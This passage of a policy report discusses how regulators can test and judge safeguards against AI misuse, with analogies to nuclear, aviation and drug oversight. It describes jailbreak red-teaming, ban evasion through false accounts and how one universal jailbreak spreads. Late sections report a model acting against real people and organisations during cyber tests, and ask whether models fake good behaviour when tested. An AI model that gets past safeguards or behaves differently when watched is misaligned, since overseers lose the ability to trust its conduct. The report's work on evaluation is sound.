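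Testers therefore have to try much harder than the attackers they represent. Suppose all 3,000 of the testers' attempts fail, but the true leak rate is 0.1%, the highest rate still plausible after that result. A real attacker who also made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Suppose the official wants to be 95% confident that an attacker making 1,500 attempts has at most a 10% chance of getting through. The leak rate would have to be below about 0.007%, and showing that would take roughly 43,000 test attempts without a leak. Automated testing can run that many, but people typing prompts by hand would struggle to.

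### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations are too optimistic if testers keep trying variations on the same idea. Someone who submits the same failed role-play 100 times with different character names has learned little more than someone who submits it once.

Statisticians can correct for this by estimating an effective number of attempts. If each tester makes *m* attempts and the results of one tester's attempts have a correlation of *r*, the effective number is approximately

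*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose 30 testers make 100 attempts each, and *r* is 0.1. Their 3,000 attempts give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Nobody knows the right value of *r* for jailbreaks, so an official should check how the conclusion changes across several plausible values.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success can rise as they go. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, no entrant had passed all eight questions by the end of the fifth day, after more than 200,000 chats if these were spread evenly over the week. The rule of three would have put the rate of complete success below 0.0015% per chat, but four entrants passed within the next two days.

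It may make more sense to count people than prompts. None of the 183 active testers in the earlier trial found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would have succeeded with similar effort. In the public demonstration, one of the 339 entrants (about 0.3%) found one. At that rate, if 10,000 people of similar ability tried, about 30 would succeed.

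A single successful jailbreak can be enough to let everyone past the safeguards, because the person who finds it can reuse it, sell it or post it online, and the next user won't need any skill. After that, the leak rate measured before the discovery is irrelevant, and protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

### Account bans and harmless leaks

Account bans limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and the developer closes an account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account has about a 3% chance of success, while one with 50 false accounts can make 150 attempts and has a 78% chance. Bans are therefore useful only if something, such as identity checks, makes it difficult to open new accounts.

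Red-team contests usually don't ban testers, who would otherwise spend most of their time opening accounts. That is sensible for measuring classifiers, but it understates how well the deployed product is protected. The developer should run a separate test in which the red team is subject to bans and has to obtain accounts as a criminal would. An attacker can still avoid bans by practising on a model with published weights or finding an approach that never triggers a block.

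A leak may also do no damage. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

One detailed answer would leave an attacker far from a biological weapon, because making the weapon would require help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, based on their best tester, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten independent steps and needs a detailed answer for every one, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The true chance would be higher, because a real attacker could retry failed steps or look elsewhere for the missing answers.

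Jailbreaks can also make a model less intelligent. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two kinds of disguise that attackers had used, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A novice who couldn't spot the mistakes might end up with useless instructions. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that a determined attacker could find one that does less damage to the answers.

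In cybersecurity, a single answer can be enough to make a jailbreak serious, because one previously unknown flaw in software that every bank uses could be worth more to a criminal than 100 ordinary flaws. Anthropic's draft scale for scoring cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise a calculated score but can't lower it. They can raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

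The scale is a reasonable way to sort leaks if someone other than the developer can check the scores. An official could use the scale to set the pass mark before testing starts, for example by allowing any number of CJS-0 results but no unfixed CJS-3 results.

### How nuclear regulators stage an attack

The NRC tests nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock enemy attacks a working plant. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits, while controllers monitor the exercise and keep it safe. The attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics come from the design basis threat. Federal law requires the NRC to hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years, and plants also run their own.

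The attackers win if they reach and pretend to destroy a complete "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. They do not win by getting over the fence, or by destroying one pump when another can do the same job. These partial successes differ from a win much as a minor jailbreak differs from a universal one.

The NRC rates the defence as effective, marginal or ineffective, or calls the exercise indeterminate if something went wrong with the exercise itself. If inspectors find a serious weakness, the plant has to correct it or put temporary protection in place before they leave.

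A few mock attacks give almost no information about how often a plant would lose. If a plant wins three out of three, the statistics alone show only that its chance of losing each one is probably below 63%. The exercises are useful because skilled attackers find specific weaknesses, which the plant then has to fix. Officials should value AI red teams for the same reason, even when there are too few attempts to estimate a leak rate.

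Critics have long complained that plants know when the attack is coming. In 2003 Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that plant owners had added guards or barriers beyond their usual defences for the NRC's earlier exercises. The mock attackers also lacked training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons. The NRC has since made the exercises more frequent and more realistic. It still gives notice, with good reason, because guards with live ammunition must protect the plant during the exercise and could otherwise mistake a mock attacker for a real one.

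A government red team can open ordinary accounts and attack a model without warning, and this puts nobody in physical danger. If the developer knows which accounts belong to the testers and when they will start, it could make its classifiers unusually strict for two weeks and assign extra staff to watch for attacks, then reverse both changes after approval. The official should therefore require an announced test before release, when testers need the developer's help, and surprise tests of the live product afterwards.

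AI safeguards need testing far more often than every three years. Developers change what their safeguards block for good reasons. For example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, and it also changed its cybersecurity safeguards to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. After a change like that, the developer should at least repeat the tests whose results could be affected.

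### Why officials should ask about false alarms

A classifier that blocked every request would pass any red-team test. An official should therefore ask how often the developer's classifier blocks harmless requests, measured on the same version and settings that the red team attacked. Otherwise the developer could submit a stricter system for testing than the one it sells to customers.

A classifier with a low overall refusal rate may still refuse many requests in one field. The newest classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, which few people would notice. But if biology made up 1% of the traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the classifier would be refusing 5% of biology requests. If the developer also closed accounts after three refusals, a biologist could expect to lose theirs after about 60 questions.

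Most blocked requests can be harmless even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose one request in 100,000 is truly dangerous and the classifier catches every one of them. If it blocks 0.05% of 10 million requests, it blocks 5,000, of which only 100 are dangerous. The other 4,900, or 98%, are false alarms. Blocking all 5,000 may well be worth it to stop the 100 dangerous requests, but a block alone would be a poor basis for reporting a user to the police.

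Anthropic faced this choice with its biology safeguards for Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology requests at launch because, it says, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers got the model sooner, but doctors and students had their biology questions answered by a weaker one. The August update was meant to help with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

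Some overlap between legitimate and harmful questions is unavoidable. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a question about the venom can't easily distinguish a drug researcher from a poisoner. Verifying who the user is may help more than training the classifier further.

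To judge the update, an official would need to know how often Fable 5 switched before and after it, broken down by the kind of user and question. The reported 85% cut in switches is not enough, because it could mean a fall from 40% of harmless biology questions to 6%, or from 4% to 0.6%. GovAI's researchers similarly recommend that developers report biology results on shared benchmarks, so that officials can compare companies' safeguards.

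High false-alarm rates can weaken security as well as annoy people. Developers face pressure to loosen classifiers that customers hate, so safeguards that customers barely tolerate at approval may not last.

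## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

An official might learn from a red-team report that skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards. The risk to the public also depends on things the testers didn't measure, such as how many criminals would spend 40 hours trying and how many of them could then carry out an attack. Engineers in other dangerous industries connect test results to a conclusion about safety by writing a safety case.

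### How a safety case works

The UK Ministry of Defence, as quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this lift is safe for eight passengers", and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can check. One might be that the cable can hold ten times the weight of a full lift, supported by a test certificate.

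The writer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the tested cable came from the same batch as the one in the lift. If it came from a different batch, even an accurate certificate doesn't show that this lift is safe.

The developer of a weak model can make an inability case, an argument that the model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards. If a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer has to show that the safeguards work.

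Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant does not increase expected harm above a set threshold, which could be a number of deaths or dollars per year. It rests on three smaller claims:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
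- The risk along that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work.

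Clymer and his co-authors also adjust for account bans. A tester who triggers a ban keeps working, but the developer adds time to their total. A separate team works out how much to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

### From hours of effort to expected misuse

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time *t*, and let *f*(*t*) describe how long different attackers are willing to work before they stop. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the expected yearly harm is

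*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, from those who soon lose interest to those who keep going for a year. To account for the safeguards, the developer adds the time *E* that an attacker spends evading them:

*p*_guarded(*t* + *E*) = *p*_unguarded(*t*)

An attacker therefore takes longer to reach the same chance of success as before. Uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

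Suppose an attacker who finishes a project has a 10% chance of causing mass harm, and one who gives up has none. The project takes 200 days without AI, 100 days with an unguarded model, and 160 days with a guarded model, because jailbreaking it adds 60 days. Suppose also that 12% of attackers would work for at least 200 days, 20% for at least 160 and 50% for at least 100. An attacker's average chance of causing mass harm is then 1.2% without AI, 2% with the guarded model and 5% with the unguarded one. The safeguards cut the model's uplift from 3.8 percentage points to 0.8, even though every attacker who persists eventually gets past them.

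The imaginary developer keeps testing after launch and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in less than a month in June, although the model was offline for most of that time.

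A month would be far too slow if an attacker could do the damage in days, as a skilled hacker might. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Their case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not apply to the illustrative cyber team described earlier, which has professional skills and $500,000.

Some of the smaller claims also rest on thin evidence. For several, including the claim that the uplift model's numbers are conservative enough, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". The argument that the model does not fake good behaviour during tests rests partly on the fact that models at the time seemed unable to do so reliably. A developer would need new evidence of that inability in 2026.

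Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is generally more helpful than having no model. Critics can at least see which of its numbers they disagree with.

### A toy calculation

A simpler calculation shows how much those numbers matter. All the inputs are invented:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| People who would try to use the model for a major attack each year | 1,000 |
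| Share who persist after the first refusals | 10% |
| Chance that a persistent attacker gets past the safeguards unnoticed | 5% |
| Chance that this leads to an attack they could not otherwise have carried out | 2% |
| Damage from each attack | $1 billion |

Multiplying the inputs gives 0.1 extra attacks a year, or an expected harm of $100 million. If the government's limit were $150 million, the model would pass.

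The third and fourth inputs are probably the least certain. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, about 0.3% of entrants found a universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts had found one in every system they had tested by the end of 2025. The right figure depends on which group real attackers resemble and how often monitoring would catch them. Evidence about what attackers could do after a jailbreak is even weaker. The next table shows the expected yearly harm if each of these two inputs could be ten times lower or higher.

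| Chance of getting past the safeguards unnoticed | 0.2% chance of an attack | 2% chance of an attack | 20% chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 50% | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The answer ranges from $1 million to $10 billion. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average is about $1.4 billion, nearly 14 times the original estimate, because the worst combination contributes more than the other eight combined. An official who uses a middle value for each input therefore tends to underestimate the expected harm.

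The table also shows which evidence is worth gathering. If better red-teaming ruled out the bottom row, the average would fall to about $204 million. That is still over the limit, so the official would next want more evidence on what attackers can do after a jailbreak.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. A 5% chance of getting past the safeguards could mean that five of the 100 persistent attackers succeed every year. Or it could mean that nobody succeeds in most years, but once every 20 years someone posts a jailbreak online and all 100 get through. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but in the second, the bad year would bring $2 billion of harm. An official should ask for an estimate of the worst plausible year as well as the average.

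Researchers have begun to build more detailed versions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack and separates several ways AI could add to the risk, such as by increasing the number of attacks or their success rate. It warns against basing decisions on its numbers without further validation, because AI models supplied some of the estimates and that method is still experimental.

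*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basis for limits on misuse. Its method separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, and accounts for how the developer releases the model. The same model could therefore pass if released only to vetted hospitals but fail if released to the public. This is a sensible way to set limits, but they will be only as reliable as the inputs used to estimate the harm.

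### The aircraft target of one in a billion

Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an aircraft system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", meaning about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The number comes from rough arithmetic that British officials did for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that these systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Regulators later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

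Nobody could show by testing alone that an aircraft's software meets this target. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test machine, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analyzed a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

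Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each bug and extrapolate from the improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. AI developers who patch jailbreaks face a similar problem, because quickly fixing the easy ones reveals little about the rare ones that remain.

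A backup system may reduce risk less than expected because, even if both systems rarely fail, they can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Layered AI safeguards could share weaknesses in the same way. Suppose refusal training misses one harmful request in 100 and a classifier misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, one harmful request in 100,000 gets through both. But suppose one in 20 of the requests that get past the refusal training also gets past the classifier, because the same disguise works on both. Then one in 2,000 gets through, which is 50 times as many. Red teams therefore need to attack the layers together.

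### What aviation uses besides testing

Since testing can't establish a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the FAA also relies on design rules and on how carefully the manufacturer works. For complex systems it accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks meant to catch mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks become stricter as the possible consequences get worse. The FAA also warns that meeting that numerical target isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

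The rule against single failures would be useful for AI because an official can apply it without estimating a probability. If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. By the same logic, a jailbreak that defeats both the refusal training and the classifier is a single failure. An official could require that no single jailbreak, stolen account or faulty setting gives an attacker material help towards mass harm. The version of GPT-5.5 that AISI first tested would probably have failed this requirement, since one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request AISI tried. OpenAI's best defence would have been evidence that its monitoring would catch the attacker in time.

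The FAA's treatment of hidden failures is also worth copying. A manufacturer has the option of showing that the failure rate multiplied by the time before someone would notice is no more than 1 in 1,000. If a classifier silently stops working once every 10,000 hours on average, the developer would have to check it at least every ten hours.

However, good process is weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because decades of flying have shown that aircraft designed this way are acceptably safe. AI developers have no comparable record to show that careful work produces effective safeguards.

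### How reactor regulators use probabilities

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents too rare to observe by combining the chances of smaller failures, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 outages, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The chance that this sequence damages the core is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five in a million per year. Engineers repeat this for every sequence they can think of and add up the results.

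The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the commission set its targets for total risk. Under its 1986 goals, a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. A similar limit applies to cancer. Because those risks are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks: less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, and less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material.

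The aircraft target is set per failure and per flight hour, while the core-damage benchmark is set per year, so the 100,000-fold difference between the two numbers does not mean the aircraft target is that much stricter. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at the limit of one in a billion per hour, its total risk is about 3 in 10,000 per year, or three times the core-damage benchmark.

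Units would matter even more for AI. If each request carried a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a service that handles a billion requests a day would have about one catastrophe a day. A target for AI should therefore cover everyone's use of the model over a year.

The NRC decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large to use its numerical objectives as licensing requirements. It instead uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough. Critics have good evidence for caution about such risk calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations showed an accident to be about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the difference fell to a factor of two.

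The NRC has nevertheless given probability a larger role for new reactors. Its Part 53 licensing rule, finished in March 2026, makes risk assessment central to decisions about safety equipment, emergency planning and security, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Applicants also propose their own measures of risk and targets for them. Letting them do so makes sense for reactors with unfamiliar designs, but an AI regulator should be slower to allow it, because a developer could choose whichever measure made its model look safest.

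### Attackers do not fail at random

Multiplying probabilities works best when failures happen at a fairly steady rate, and nobody has such a rate for attackers, who learn, share methods and choose the weakest target. Unlike a pump in a power station, an attacker might also study the system and wait until a failure would do the most harm.

Aviation and nuclear regulators recognise this limit. The FAA's safety analysis covers outside events such as birds and lightning but excludes sabotage. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Citing the aircraft or reactor numbers as precedents for an AI misuse target is misleading because they don't cover deliberate attacks.

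But an official can still ask how long a specified attacker would need to defeat the safeguards. Testers can measure that without knowing how many such attackers exist. The regulator would then use the rough estimate of expected harm only to help decide which attackers the safeguards must stop and how confident officials should be that they do. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards stop those attackers, but wouldn't have to prove how many criminals will try next year.

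The hours needed to bypass the safeguards will also fall as techniques spread, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after launch. An official should treat every estimate of effort as out of date once a relevant new technique becomes public.

### When a safety case becomes a sales pitch

A developer writes its safety case to win approval, so it has an incentive to collect favourable evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

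AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that has had no known disaster. One remedy is to require them to include the evidence against each claim. Under this rule, a safety case for Fable 5 that cited the public contest would also have had to report AISI's partial jailbreak and explain why the model was still safe enough. The rule makes omissions easier to spot, though it won't stop a dishonest developer.

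*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises existing AI safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering, also calls for attention to a system throughout its life. Some of the changes that engineers made to the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems over the years, for example, contributed to the danger. An AI developer should likewise have to revise the safety case when it changes a classifier or gives a model new tools.

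### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can judge most misuse risks by examining a model. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way for a model to avoid writing any phishing emails would be to refuse to write emails at all.

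Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Many of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, and the hardest steps happen away from the computer. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as filters that catch phishing emails. They also think red teams should give early warning of new attacks, since the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is "always yes".

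Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context is persuasive. As *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes, safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against a finding that covers named users, functions and safeguards, including account checks and monitoring. They consider it far easier to detect misuse afterwards from an account's many requests than to build safety into the model.

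Some measures inside the model are still worthwhile. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that developers should choose case by case whether to act on the model, the surrounding system or the way people use it. Mythos 5 turned software flaws into working attacks in 88% of Anthropic's Firefox trials. When a model can do this, blocking that function for the public denies attackers help that an email filter can't block.

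The estimate should also include defences outside the model. If companies installed security updates faster, and this halved the chance that a jailbreak led to a major attack, the original estimate in the toy calculation would fall from $100 million to $50 million without any change to the model. But an official should count only defences that already work, because an AI developer can't make a hospital install its updates.

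## Who checks the evidence

A developer runs most of the tests in its own safety case and decides which results to include. Before an official relies on that case, someone with no stake in approval has to confirm that the tests happened as described and that nothing important is missing. American regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors each divide this work differently between themselves and the companies.

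### How drug, aircraft and reactor regulators check

Drug companies run their own trials, but they send the FDA the data for each patient as well as the averages. The agency's statisticians rerun the analysis and try alternatives, such as counting dropouts as treatment failures.

Rerunning a company's analysis can't expose invented patients, because the calculations work just as well on made-up data. So FDA inspectors visit clinics and compare the company's data with patients' charts. In 2002 they found signs of fraud at the practice of an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and she later went to prison. But the health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

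The AI equivalent of patient data is the full log of every red-team attempt. An official who saw only the scores from Anthropic's 2025 classifier trial would not have known that many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the grading more than the safeguards.

The FAA relies much more on the manufacturer. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to make findings on its behalf, for example that a part meets a rule. When Congress investigated the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that does this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. The FAA has good reasons for this arrangement. Boeing's engineers know the design better than anyone else, and the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

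The NRC does most of the checking itself. Its reviewers question the applicant and run their own calculations on important parts of the design. The applicant pays for the reviewers' time by the hour but can't choose them. Once a plant is running, the NRC stations resident inspectors there, usually at least two, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, separately reviews applications and publishes its advice.

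Even inspectors who work at a plant every day can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel liner. The damage had developed over several years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors were on site. Outside advisers can also lose influence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by law.

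### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people and leading regulators to ground the plane. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

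In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if two kinds of sensor indicated an extreme manoeuvre. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the requirement for a second kind of sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger the system repeatedly.

According to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

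The FAA also handed over more of the checking as the project went on. The inspector general found that Boeing's unit was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans at the start and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete function, so officials who each saw one part could not judge the whole. The panel thought that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have asked for a closer look, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

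The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 was harsher. It described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA who answered a 2016 company survey, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also blamed FAA managers, who had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions.

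Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and about later changes to them. Before the FAA delegates a finding about a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

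An AI developer's employees who test a classifier have the same problem if their managers want to launch next week. An official could reasonably let them repeat a routine test after a small update. A new capability or a new kind of safeguard needs outside testers, and at least one of them has to see the whole system. The developer should also have to report late changes, because the FAA's training officials approved a manual based on an outdated version of MCAS.

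### What happens when the client picks the auditor

Outside auditors have managers and clients too. The best evidence on how this affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Working with the state regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 240 that kept the old system and a group of 233 that got a new one. In the new system:

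- the researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- other technical staff visited a random 20% of the sites to repeat the measurements; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors.

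Under the old system, a clean report was almost no evidence that a plant complied with the limit. Auditors reported violations at 7 of every 100 plants. If all 7 were real, then 52 of the 93 plants that passed were also breaking the limit. That is about 56%, barely lower than the 59% for plants in general.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The plants apparently cleaned up because the regulator was now getting accurate reports.

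The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Smoke is also far easier to measure than resistance to jailbreaks, so a false smoke reading is easier to catch. Both are reasons to be cautious about how large the effect would be in AI. But an AI auditor has more room for judgement than someone reading a gauge, and so more ways to please a client without lying outright.

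### Government testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is the closest thing the United States has to an NRC review staff for AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It also tested Fable 5's safeguards in June.

The office is small for that job. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 financial year. If each tester costs $300,000 a year including computing, $10 million pays for about 33 people. If each 30-day review needs ten of them, they could examine three models at once, and almost nobody would be left to retest models already on sale. Britain's institute, by comparison, began in 2023 with £100 million.

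*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, March 2026) urged Congress to authorise CAISI in law and increase its funding. Its author, Yusuf Mahmood, argues that the government struggles to compete with industry for AI experts because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme launched in December 2025, had brought in only 10 people by late May.

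More money would not settle who directs the testers. By November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House can fairly expect to hear quickly about a national security threat, but it had also spent June in a public quarrel with Anthropic. A developer in that position, or a rival who suspected favouritism, would want to know that the testers wrote down their results before any political appointee saw them.

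The UK's AISI has shown how much a skilled government team can add. It partly defeated Fable 5's safeguards when thousands of contest entries had failed, and it found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But it has no power over American releases, and American officials can't order it to run tests.

AISI's own tests have also shown that testers need checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the July tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. AISI published its own account on 4 August. Officials should expect that openness from every tester and require proof before a test begins that the model can't reach outsiders.

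### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators have had deeper access to some companies than any government is publicly known to have had. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

The August 2026 report shows why a company's own checks are not enough. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then had to revise its earlier assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. The FAA limits this kind of silent failure by requiring regular checks of hidden equipment.

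*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, so they might not agree if Anthropic made the same claim about its next, more capable model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

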